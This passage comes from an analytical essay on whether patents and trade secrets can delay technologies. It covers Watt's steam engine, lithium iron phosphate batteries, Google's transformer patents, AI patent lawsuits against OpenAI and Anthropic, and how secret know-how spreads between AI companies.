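The clearest contrast is between Celera's contracts and gene patents, since both concerned human genes and Williams worked on both studies. Eisenberg had suggested an explanation in 2008, which she called the burden of inertia. A patent owner has to find and sue infringers, so work goes ahead unless the owner acts. Someone who needs a private database or a stock of mice has to ask for access before starting. High transaction costs therefore discourage patent owners from suing small users, but they also keep those users from getting access to private databases.

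Celera's users had to accept its terms before seeing the data and negotiate before selling a product. The sequence in a gene patent, by contrast, is published, and a university laboratory could work on it for years without hearing from the owner. This difference also fits what Walsh and his colleagues found about cell lines and patents. The appeals court cases don't really conflict with it, because the owners in those cases had already shown that they would go to court. Murray and Stern's result fits less well, because citations fell when patents issued even though most academics in the surveys paid no attention to patents. A few well-publicised disputes, such as the one over DuPont's mice, may have made some scientists more careful, or the fall may partly reflect citation habits.

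Patents pose a greater risk to commercial users than to academics. A laboratory that sells genetic tests advertises them and earns money that a patent owner can claim, and these laboratories were the ones that most often gave up a test. Galasso and Schankerman's results by company size suggest that bargaining also matters. A large company facing a large patent owner usually has patents to trade, while a start-up often has only cash. The leading AI developers look more like the large companies in this respect, so the average effect of 50% would be a poor guide to how patents might slow them.

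Differences between fields are harder to explain. In *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?*, Burk and Lemley (2001) argued that the same American appeals court, applying the same patent statute, demanded detailed disclosure from biotechnology inventors and very little from software inventors. This tended to produce many narrow patents in biotechnology and fewer, much broader ones in software. Narrow patents are easier to work around, which might help explain why invalidating a patent led to more work in computers but not in drugs. However, the argument does not cover medical instruments, and courts have changed the law on both biotechnology and software patents since 2001.

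The number of patents in a field is, by comparison, a poor predictor of whether patents will hold it back. Barnett (2015), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, looked at markets with intensive patenting and litigation and found little evidence that innovation or output had fallen or been delayed. *Whither the Research Anticommons?* revisited Heller and Eisenberg's prediction about sixteen years after they made it and concluded that the anticommons had not materialised to a significant degree. Individual patents could still have done real harm, because a market can grow quickly even while some firms avoid certain inventions. But both conclusions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large number of patents is enough by itself to stop a field from progressing.

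### Watt's condenser

The evidence on whether patents can hold back a whole technology is historical, and it over-represents technologies that succeeded. The patent fights over aircraft, sewing machines and radio are famous partly because all three products reached the market. If patents ever prevented a technology outright, the case may have gone unnoticed because no product appeared. The known cases can still show how long a determined owner with one strong patent position kept others back.

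In 1769 James Watt patented a way to make steam engines use much less coal. Existing engines cooled their steam inside the main cylinder, which then had to heat up again for the next stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel instead. An Act of Parliament in 1775 extended his patent until 1800. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged customers a third of what they saved on coal compared with an older engine. Their best customers were the mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive, and many of the mine owners came to resent the payments.

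Some Cornish engineers built engines without permission. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower had patented a compound engine, which used the same steam in two cylinders, one after the other. It also needed a condenser, and Boulton and Watt treated it as an infringement. They took Hornblower and another engineer, Edward Bull, to court and won a decisive ruling in 1799, when Watt's patent had a year left. Arthur Woolf revived the compound design in 1804, when he patented a version that used steam at higher pressure.

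The more important dispute concerns high-pressure engines. Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure and got most of their force from the vacuum created when the steam condensed. A high-pressure engine can be far smaller, small enough to fit on a locomotive. Watt considered such engines dangerous and did not develop them. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, ran a high-pressure steam carriage on the road in 1801 and a locomotive on rails in 1804.

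The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), treat this timing as evidence that Watt's patent delayed the industry. They estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year over the following thirty years. They say fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

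*Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), by George Selgin and John Turner, disputes the claim that Watt's patent delayed high-pressure steam engines. A high-pressure engine can release its used steam into the air, so it doesn't need the condenser that the patent covered. Selgin and Turner suggest the patent may even have hastened the development of these engines by giving Trevithick a reason to avoid condensers.

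The dates mostly support Selgin and Turner. Oliver Evans, an American not bound by the British patent, got his own high-pressure engine working at about the same time as Trevithick. If the patent had been the main obstacle, engineers abroad should have been well ahead. The great improvement in Cornish engines came after 1811, when the mines began to publish monthly figures on each engine's performance, rather than directly after the patent expired in 1800. Britain would have installed more engines after 1800 anyway, as its factories multiplied.

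On this evidence, Watt's patent delayed high-pressure engines by a few years at most, and perhaps not at all. It delayed compound engines more, by up to the 23 years between Hornblower's patent and Woolf's. That figure is an upper limit because the compound design offered little advantage until engineers were willing to use higher pressures. Both kinds of engine were in use within a few years of the patent's end.

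### A battery that China could make

Lithium iron phosphate is a material for the positive electrode of a rechargeable battery. It is cheaper than the main alternatives because it contains no nickel or cobalt, and it is less likely to catch fire, but it stores less energy for its weight. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas identified it in the 1990s. The material conducts electricity poorly, but researchers connected with Hydro-Québec, the Canadian power company, found that a thin carbon coating largely solved the problem.

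A manufacturer therefore needed rights to both the material and the coating. Because the university licensed its patent to Hydro-Québec, the two sets of rights formed a single blocking position rather than an anticommons. The owners defended it vigorously in North America. Their dispute with A123 Systems, a battery company that grew out of Massachusetts Institute of Technology research, began in 2006 and was settled only in 2011.

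Patents restricted Chinese manufacturers less. In 2011, the Chinese patent office invalidated the carbon-coating patent at the request of the country's battery industry. Accounts from the battery trade also describe an understanding that Chinese firms would pay no fees on batteries they sold at home. The carmaker BYD had put lithium iron phosphate into a plug-in car in 2008, and Chinese companies later used it in large numbers of buses and cars. By the early 2020s, nearly all of the world's production was in China. In 2020, Tesla began using the material in cars it built in Shanghai. The most important patents expired around 2022.

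Western carmakers adopted the battery about a decade after Chinese ones, but patents can't account for the whole gap. Carmakers willing to pay could get a licence, and A123 made these cells in the United States until it went bankrupt in 2012. Most Western carmakers wanted longer range, which favoured nickel batteries. Around 2020, Chinese firms found ways to pack more cells into the same space, which partly made up for the battery's shorter range. Tesla switched to it before the patents expired, which suggests that this improvement and the lower price mattered at least as much as the patents.

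Worldwide, the patents delayed lithium iron phosphate batteries by much less than a decade, and may barely have delayed them at all, because large manufacturers were working in China, where the patents hardly applied. The lasting effect was on where the industry grew and who learnt to run it. When Ford announced in 2023 that it would make these batteries in Michigan, it planned to license the technology from CATL, a Chinese company.

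## Patents on AI methods

The transformer is the nearest thing in AI to Watt's condenser. Google researchers developed this neural-network design for translation, and nearly all of today's language models use it. Google has held American patents on it since 2019. In that time OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have built their models on transformers, and Google is not known to have sued any of them over the patents.

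### What Google's patents cover

Google filed its first patent application for the transformer on 23 May 2017, twenty days before its researchers published the design in *Attention Is All You Need*. Trea, a patent database, dates the first US patent to October 2019. A second patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), has eighteen *claims*, the numbered paragraphs that define what nobody else may do without permission.

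The broadest claim covers *self-attention* in a network that produces its output one item at a time. A language model treats text as a sequence of short pieces, roughly words, and calculates three lists of numbers for each piece: a query, a key and a value. To update piece *i*, it compares that piece's query with the key of each piece so far, converts each match into a weight *wᵢⱼ*, and adds up the weighted values, *Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ*. In "The dog slept because it was tired", the query for "it" might match the key for "dog" most closely, so the new representation of "it" would draw mainly on "dog".

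A developer infringes a patent claim only by using every element of it, or a close equivalent of each. The broadest claim in the 2020 patent also requires the part of the network that writes the output to receive a representation of every item in the input. This describes the original translation system, in which an encoder read a sentence and a decoder wrote the translation. Most chatbots have only a decoder, so their makers could argue that the claim does not cover them. That argument is weaker against other Google patents. *Patent 3144674 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) includes a Canadian claim to generating output without an encoder, and Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists a US patent from January 2023 on a "decoder-only" design.

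Google also applied in Europe, as the European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) shows. It can keep obtaining American patents by filing new claims on its original description. Patent Leaderboard's *Illia Polosukhin* lists one from February 2025. These later patents do not last longer, because the twenty-year term runs from Google's international application of 23 May 2018. The whole family should expire in May 2038.

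Until then, a developer that Google refused to license would need another design. Researchers have built language models without self-attention, such as Mamba (2023), which keeps a running summary of the text instead of referring back to every earlier piece. Switching to such a design in 2020 would probably have delayed a developer somewhat and made its models somewhat worse, but it would not have stopped development.

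### Thousands of patents and 53 lawsuits

The US patent office granted 426 patents in the class that includes neural networks and machine learning in 2008, and more than 32,000 in 2025. The patent lawyer Alexis Cohen gives these figures in Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). Owners asserted patents from this class in only 53 lawsuits filed in US district courts in 2025. That is about one lawsuit for every 600 patents granted that year, and the rate is much lower relative to all the patents in force.

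Few of these patents cover anything that a developer of transformative AI would need. The lawsuits Cohen describes involve inventions for detecting vaping and bullying, predicting how people will interact with vehicles, and analysing heart scans. Cohen expects many more suits over the next few years, because patent litigation over smartphones also took off several years after the phones went on sale.

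*Global AI Patent Surge*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports 2026 figures on generative AI from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO counts *patent families*, which are groups of applications for the same invention. Patent offices published more than 56,000 new families in 2024 and 2025, more than in the whole previous decade. Over 43,000 of them came from China. The American total rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025.

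SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is the largest holder, with nearly 3,000 patent families. Alphabet, Google's parent company, leads the American firms with 1,083. SoftBank filed almost all of its applications in 2023, so a company can top this ranking within a year without inventing any method that other developers rely on. The figures also include applications that no patent office has approved.

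Amy Semet, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, matched the US patent office's database of AI patents to district court outcomes. Her summary appears in Charles River Associates' *IP Literature Watch* (2026). Among cases decided on the merits, courts were significantly more likely to invalidate AI patents than similar patents on other inventions. They were also less likely to find infringement. Both differences remained when Semet compared AI software patents only with other software patents.

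Most patent cases settle, and developers have more reason to settle when the patent against them is strong. Semet's results therefore don't show how likely a typical AI patent is to survive. The comparison with other patents is more reliable, unless AI cases settle for different reasons.

### Is a method of machine learning an abstract idea?

Semet traces most of the extra invalidations to a rule about what can be patented. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial deals to reduce the risk that one side would not pay. Judges now ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept. Carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer does not count as an inventive concept. Machine learning is largely mathematics that runs on computers, so many AI patents are vulnerable.

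Calvin and Leung reported in 2020 that the patent office was initially rejecting over 90% of AI-related applications, many of them as abstract ideas. Applicants can amend their claims and try again, and the number of patents granted in 2025 shows that many eventually succeeded.

The appeals court for patent cases went further in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), which concerned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. It held that applying generic machine learning in a particular setting does not by itself make an invention patentable. The ruling threatens patents like those in Cohen's examples, but it is less of a threat to the transformer patents because the court did not rule out patents on inventions that improve machine learning itself. A method that every frontier developer needs is probably such an improvement, so the ruling is least likely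 to invalidate the patents that could most obstruct AI development.

The patent office has meanwhile become more receptive to AI patents. Its director, John Squires, has argued that a blanket exclusion of AI inventions "jeopardizes America's leadership", as Foley & Lardner note. In September 2025, a panel that included Squires set aside the rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a method of training a model on new tasks while preserving its ability at old ones. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners and updated their guidance to match.

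Courts do not have to follow that guidance. If they keep ruling as they do now, the patent office will issue more patents that judges later strike down, and developers will have to pay lawyers to find out which ones. A new Supreme Court decision or an Act of Congress could also change the rule. At the patent office's own tribunal, where challengers mostly have to argue that an invention was obvious or not new, Cohen found that patent owners won at least partly in most cases. AI patents could therefore become considerably stronger if courts stopped treating so many of them as abstract ideas.

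### Methods that run on private servers

An owner with a valid patent still has to show that the developer uses the patented method. A customer can see what a chatbot writes but not how the company trained it. Companies used to supply much of the evidence by publishing their methods, and Calvin and Leung warned that owners could use this research to prove infringement. OpenAI's uninformative description of GPT-5 gives a patent owner much less evidence.

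Secrecy does not protect a developer completely. Once a suit is under way, the court can order the developer to hand over internal documents and let experts examine its code. But the patent owner needs enough facts to make a plausible accusation before it can demand any of this. A patent on a model's basic design is easier to enforce than one on a training procedure, because developers often say publicly that their models are transformers, and anyone can inspect the structure of a model with published weights. Neither the statements nor the weights reveal which of several training methods the developer used.

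### Payment instead of a ban

Until 2006, American courts almost always ordered a losing infringer to stop. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court held that a patent owner seeking such an order must show that it has suffered harm that cannot be undone, that money would not make up for it, that the order is fair given the hardship to each side, and that the public would not suffer. A company that only collects licence fees usually fails this test, because money can make up for its loss. The court can then set a royalty and let the infringer carry on.

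Patent owners still ask courts to ban the use of their inventions. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a non-profit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic over two patents on neural networks inspired by neuroscience. Blake Brittain of Reuters reported that the foundation wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. Research bodies have occasionally won such orders since 2006. In 2007 a Texas court granted one to Australia's national science agency over a Wi-Fi patent, but that order affected one maker of networking equipment. A judge would probably hesitate longer before shutting down a service that millions of people use.

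A patent holder has a better chance of winning a ban if it competes directly with the infringer and is losing customers to it. For the transformer, that patent holder is Google. If Google had stopped OpenAI from using transformers, Google could still have built them itself. The ban would have affected which company reached each stage of AI first, but it would have delayed the technology by no more than OpenAI's lead over Google and anyone Google chose to license.

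A patent owner cannot get a court order stopping the American government from using an invention. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 court decision confirming that the government may use a patented invention without permission and that the owner can only claim payment. The law also protects companies that use an invention for the government with its authorisation. If the American government decided to build transformative AI, patents might make the project more expensive but could not legally stop it.

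### Patents that stop at the border

Anyone can use a method in a country where nobody has patented it. According to Foley & Lardner, only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 included filings in two or more jurisdictions. Chinese applicants mostly file at home, so most of China's 43,000 recent families don't restrict a laboratory in California.

Foley & Lardner warn that Chinese and Japanese owners may extend their patents abroad as their portfolios mature, but they can do this only for fairly recent inventions. An owner normally has a year from its first application to start applying in other countries. After that, its own published application can count against it as an earlier disclosure. Most patent families that have been domestic for several years will therefore remain so.

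Patent offices can also disagree about the same invention. In 2017 Google obtained a US patent on handling rare words in neural translation. Slator, a translation industry news site, reported that the European Patent Office refused the European application for lack of an inventive step in October 2023, eight years after Google filed it.

A developer may be able to use a patented training method abroad and bring the finished model home. American law forbids importing a product made abroad with a patented process, but the appeals court held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this applies to physical goods and not to information. A trained model is a file of numbers, so the same reasoning may cover it, though courts have not settled the point. This would help only with patents on training, because a company that ran a transformer on American servers would still be using Google's patented design.

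### Why the largest owners have not sued

Large technology companies collect patents partly to deter one another from suing. Calvin and Leung quote Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, who in 2013 compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Each company needs enough patents to make a rival fear a countersuit, which need not concern AI. If Google sued over machine learning, the other company could respond with patents on search, phones or drones. In 2011 Google paid about $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola, and analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents.

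Suppose, using invented figures, that a patent lawsuit costs $5 million to bring and has a 20% chance of winning $100 million. Suing is worth $15 million on average to a patent owner who doesn't risk a countersuit. But if the defendant could respond with a suit that would cost the owner $40 million on average, the owner should expect to lose $25 million by suing. An owner might therefore choose not to enforce a valuable patent.

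Fear of a countersuit can't fully explain why Google didn't sue over its transformer patents, because OpenAI had few patents of its own for most of this period, though its partner Microsoft had one of the largest collections in the industry. A court might also have ruled Google's patents invalid, and suing would have damaged the company's standing with researchers, many of whom object to patents on basic techniques. Google had also invested in Anthropic, so it had less reason to sue that company. Google may have used the patents in private licensing talks, which companies rarely disclose.

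*Patent assertion companies* earn money by licensing patents and suing over them. They make no products, so a defendant has nothing to countersue over. For them the lawsuit in the example is worth $15 million. Universities are in nearly the same position. Robert (2026) reports in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once since May 2026. Patent lawyers quoted there expect more suits over AI and data centres, and compare them to the litigation that followed the internet boom, Wi-Fi and smartphones.

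Some of those suits will have little to do with AI methods. MIT's latest case concerns Adams Bridge, an open-source chip design that Microsoft uses in its data centres to speed up encryption, not to train or run AI models. Many of the suits will end in payment, because an assertion company makes nothing from a developer that closes down. In the example above, the defendant would lose $20 million on average, plus its own legal costs, so both sides would gain from settling for, say, $18 million. Twenty such settlements would cost $360 million, which could ruin a start-up but is a small part of what a frontier developer spends on computing.

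### Three scenarios from 2020

Calvin and Leung sketched three ways that companies' use of patents might develop, as illustrations rather than predictions. The stand-off might continue, with developers still publishing their research. A large company or patent assertion companies might break it, and developers would then become secretive to protect ideas they hoped to patent and to avoid giving evidence to anyone who might sue. Developers might instead license their patents to one another in pools, perhaps only to members who followed agreed ethical rules.

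Parts of all three have happened. The largest developers have not sued one another over the basic methods of machine learning, and the lawsuits have come from outsiders. Calvin and Leung had named IBM as a company that might start a patent fight between developers, since it had many AI patents and a struggling main business. Instead, IBM joined the founders of the Shared AI License Foundation, the patent commons of April 2026.

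| Owner | Developer | Subject of the patents | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular Computing | Google | AI chips | Both sides dropped the case in March 2024 |
| MITII | OpenAI | Includes electronic messaging | Ended in May 2026, and MITII cannot sue again on the same claims |
| University of Tennessee Research Foundation | Anthropic | Neuroscience-inspired networks | Filed in July 2026, no known ruling |
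| Many Worlds 2T Innovations | OpenAI | Retrieval, personalisation, content generation | Filed in August 2026, no known ruling |
| Flinn AI Technologies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Attention, reasoning, retrieval, memory, autonomous actions | Filed in November 2026, no known ruling |

Smaller AI companies face similar claims. In May 2026, one patent owner sued five makers of transcription and customer-service software over a neural-network patent (Weld 2026, *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware*).

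Singular Computing's case against Google shows how slowly these disputes move. ITPro's *Google looks to “set the record straight”* reported during the trial that the company wanted up to $7 billion for Google's alleged copying of its technology in the chips that run Google's AI. The case lasted 1,536 days, according to *Singular Computing v. Google*, a page from the patent-data company PatSnap, and Google released new generations of the chips during that time. A suit filed in November 2026 that took equally long would end in January 2031, so a developer that expects to build transformative AI before then has little reason to wait for the verdict. PatSnap notes that the end of MITII's case did not invalidate its patents, so MITII could still use them against other developers.

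Flinn's two cases come closest to a claim on a necessary method. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported the suit against Anthropic. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog post that ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints, gives more detail. It names the inventors as Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny and dates their applications to August 2015 and January 2016. The patent office issued the five patents only in 2025, after both developers had built their businesses on transformers. Shapiro warned about this order of events, in which a patent appears after the manufacturer has committed to a design.

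The five patents contain 1,080 claims, compared with eighteen in Google's 2020 patent. Flinn needs to win on only one claim, but a claim broad enough to cover every transformer would be open to challenge based on earlier research. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues described an attention mechanism for translation in 2014, in a paper cited in Google's patent. Flinn could rely on narrower claims, which add features such as adjusting the processing according to how uncertain the system is. It would then have to prove that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models work that way, and the companies might be able to change their models so that they don't.

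*OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) describes a suit in which Many Worlds 2T is also asserting five patents against OpenAI. These patents may well have the same inventors as Flinn's. Flinn and Moneypenny patented earlier work through ManyWorlds, a Houston company, and the two sets of patents cover overlapping subjects, though the similar company names don't prove a connection. If the inventors are the same, OpenAI might be able to resolve both suits with one settlement instead of negotiating with two owners who set their prices independently.

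Developers have become more secretive, as Calvin and Leung imagined they would if patent lawsuits broke out, but lawsuits were not the main cause. OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, more than three years before the suits by Many Worlds 2T and Flinn. Secrecy also suits the assets developers most want to protect. Charles River Associates, who include findings from Nikolaus Thumm and Gabriel Glänte's interviews with 27 specialists in AI research and patents in the United States and Europe, report that companies typically rely on trade secrets, not patents, for their most valuable AI assets. These include training data, engineering pipelines and the weights of finished models.

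## Secret know-how split among AI companies

Suppose transformative AI depends on a few dozen insights about how to train and run a model, and each frontier developer has found some but not all of them and publishes none. This resembles an anticommons, because every company needs something that a rival is keeping secret. But trade secret law, unlike patent law, lets a company use what it discovers independently. A developer that lacks an insight can keep looking for it, so the barrier is the time it takes to find.

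### Ten missing insights

Imagine a company that lacks ten insights and searches for all of them at once. Each takes a year to find on average, and finding one makes the others neither easier nor harder. Suppose also that the chance of finding an insight in the next month stays the same however long the search has lasted, which statisticians call an exponential waiting time. With ten searches running, the first success comes after a tenth of a year on average. Nine searches remain, so the next success takes another ninth of a year, and so on until the last insight takes a full year by itself. The expected total is

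1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.9 years.

If each insight takes three months on average, the company has all ten after about nine months. The total time grows slowly with the number of insights. A hundred insights averaging a year each would take 5.2 years.

The delay is much longer if researchers can't look for each insight until they have the previous one. The waits then add up to ten years if each insight takes a year on average, or two and a half years if each takes three months. A company with only enough people to pursue one insight at a time faces the same delay. One unusually hard insight also adds more delay than several ordinary ones. If a company pursues all ten at once, and nine take a year on average but the tenth takes five, the expected total rises from 2.9 years to about 5.7.

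The technology is delayed only until the first company finds all the insights it lacks, which is sooner than a typical company would. If five companies each lacked ten insights and searched independently, the first to find all ten would take about 1.7 years on average. Having several companies search shortens the delay less if the same insights are hard for all of them to find.

Secrets also leak. Suppose that, on average, a company would take a year to rediscover an insight and four months to learn it through a leak. The company gets the insight by whichever route comes first, so its average wait falls to three months. A modest amount of leaking would therefore cut the delay from 2.9 years to nine months.

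### How far the followers trail

Nobody can count the secrets a company lacks, but several groups have measured how long it takes to match a rival's model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and compares closed models, which only their developers can run, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects these comparisons over time. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight kept private so that developers can't train on the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute looked at hacking ability, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

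| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, October 2025 | Epoch AI | about 3 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
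| Hacking ability, August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

The private benchmarks probably give the better estimate, since a developer can tune its model to questions it has seen. The lags also measure only how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored nine points higher on the same index, a gap that open developers still had to close.

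These figures compare release dates, so they leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 in full 218 days after it finished training the model. A follower could therefore be several months further behind what a rival has built in private than these figures suggest.

However, missing know-how can explain only part of why some AI companies are behind the leaders, because they are also short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

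Even if secret know-how explained a follower's entire lag, that would imply only a short wait for each secret. A follower that needed ten insights and found them all in parallel within seven months would take an average of about 2.4 months to find each one. Adding another seven months for the delay before release would raise the average to just under five months.

### After OpenAI's first reasoning model

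On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent *reasoning model*, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to matching o1-preview, and an updated version matched it in May. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that catching up took 8.5 months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used to train o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had a reasoning model working within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

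Later catch-ups were quicker. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made AI agents reliable enough for much everyday work, and the open model Kimi K2.6 overtook it on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks in 4.8 months. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each new type of model, but this trend rests on only three types, and they chose the models and benchmarks to represent each.

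When a company releases a product, rivals learn that something is possible, even if they do not learn how it was done. Epoch AI gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a rival within seven months, which scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

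Rivals see much less evidence of a secret that only makes training cheaper. They may not know that they lack it, and so may have no reason to look for it. The quick copying of o1 is therefore weak evidence of how long such a secret would last.

A developer that lacks one large idea can fall far behind before finding it. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. At those rates, a developer that never learnt how to build reasoning models would fall about seven months further behind the frontier each year.

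### A few large ideas or many small ones

The ten-insight calculation assumes that the company needs every insight. This is plausible if AI advances through a few large ideas, but if it advances through hundreds of small ones, a company can do without most of its rivals' ideas.

Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each improvement saved. Most cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so together they made training 7.9 times more efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

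Two changes stood out because they save more computation as models get larger. They were the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, and the Chinchilla rule, a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of data it trains on. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. The two changes together contributed a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since none of the transformers they trained for these comparisons had more than 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

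Google researchers published the transformer, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind published Chinchilla. If the estimate is roughly right, these were the two most valuable discoveries of the period. If Google had kept both secret, its rivals would have faced one owner with a large lead rather than secrets spread across the industry.

Better training data may matter more than either. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the gains since 2019 from improved models with those from improved collections of web text, and found the data more important. That comparison began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it left out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows that software progress may consist mostly of better data, plus a handful of ideas that bring gains at large scale. Good data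 comes from many separate decisions about what to extract and filter out, and a rival can make different decisions and still get a good result.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to see how much such know-how separates one company from another. For the best models, training computation explained 80–90% of performance. Company-specific advantages mattered more among smaller models, where one large developer matched the performance of small developers with about one-sixtieth of the computation. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a 41-fold difference between a developer's more and less efficient models. This spread suggests that a company's know-how is less uniform than the idea of a secret recipe implies, though the company may have built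 those models for different purposes.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, the clearest recent example of a valuable secret, and relied on outside estimates of the computation behind many large closed models. Still, their result suggests that a developer can often make up for a missing secret by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, lacking a secret that would double efficiency delays a company by about six months, and lacking one that would increase efficiency tenfold delays it by about twenty.

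A company's supply of chips also affects how quickly it can rediscover an idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A company with few chips could therefore test the right idea and discard it.

### How secrets get out

Publication is the easiest way for know-how to spread between AI companies, but they are publishing less of it. According to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, developers are disclosing less about their training data and model sizes. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. Developers of open-weight models still reveal a good deal, which closed developers can read without publishing anything in return.

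People carry secrets when they change jobs. Many employers use non-compete clauses, which forbid a departing employee to work for a rival for a time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI research are based, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. Its courts also won't block a hire merely because the employee would be tempted to use a former employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore move straight from one laboratory to another. The law forbids taking confidential files or passing on secrets, but the researcher will still remember which approaches failed. English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, so someone leaving a London laboratory may have to wait for months.

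Elon Musk's xAI has tried to use trade secret law against a rival that hired its staff. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

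xAI filed an amended complaint that concentrated on how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin dismissed that too, on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to discuss past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and that a different rule could make employers liable for ordinary interview questions. She also barred xAI from amending its complaint again, because continuing would be "futile", as reported in South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

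Lin based her ruling on xAI's allegations, without a trial, so she did not decide whether Li took anything. The FBI was investigating him separately. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Tishler, a lawyer, pointed out that a successful prosecution would give xAI official proof of a theft. xAI would still have had to show what OpenAI knew about it. Companies can therefore pursue an individual who copies files but will find it hard to stop a rival from hiring people who know their secrets.

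In July 2026, the federal appeals court that would hear most Californian cases ruled in a dispute between two makers of electrical equipment, and its decision made trade secret claims easier to defend against. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the court ordered a new trial because the jury had been wrongly told that the accused company had to prove the secrets could have been discovered lawfully. Apple is also suing OpenAI over trade secrets, but Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight* describes that case as a dispute about consumer hardware, so it has little bearing on model training.

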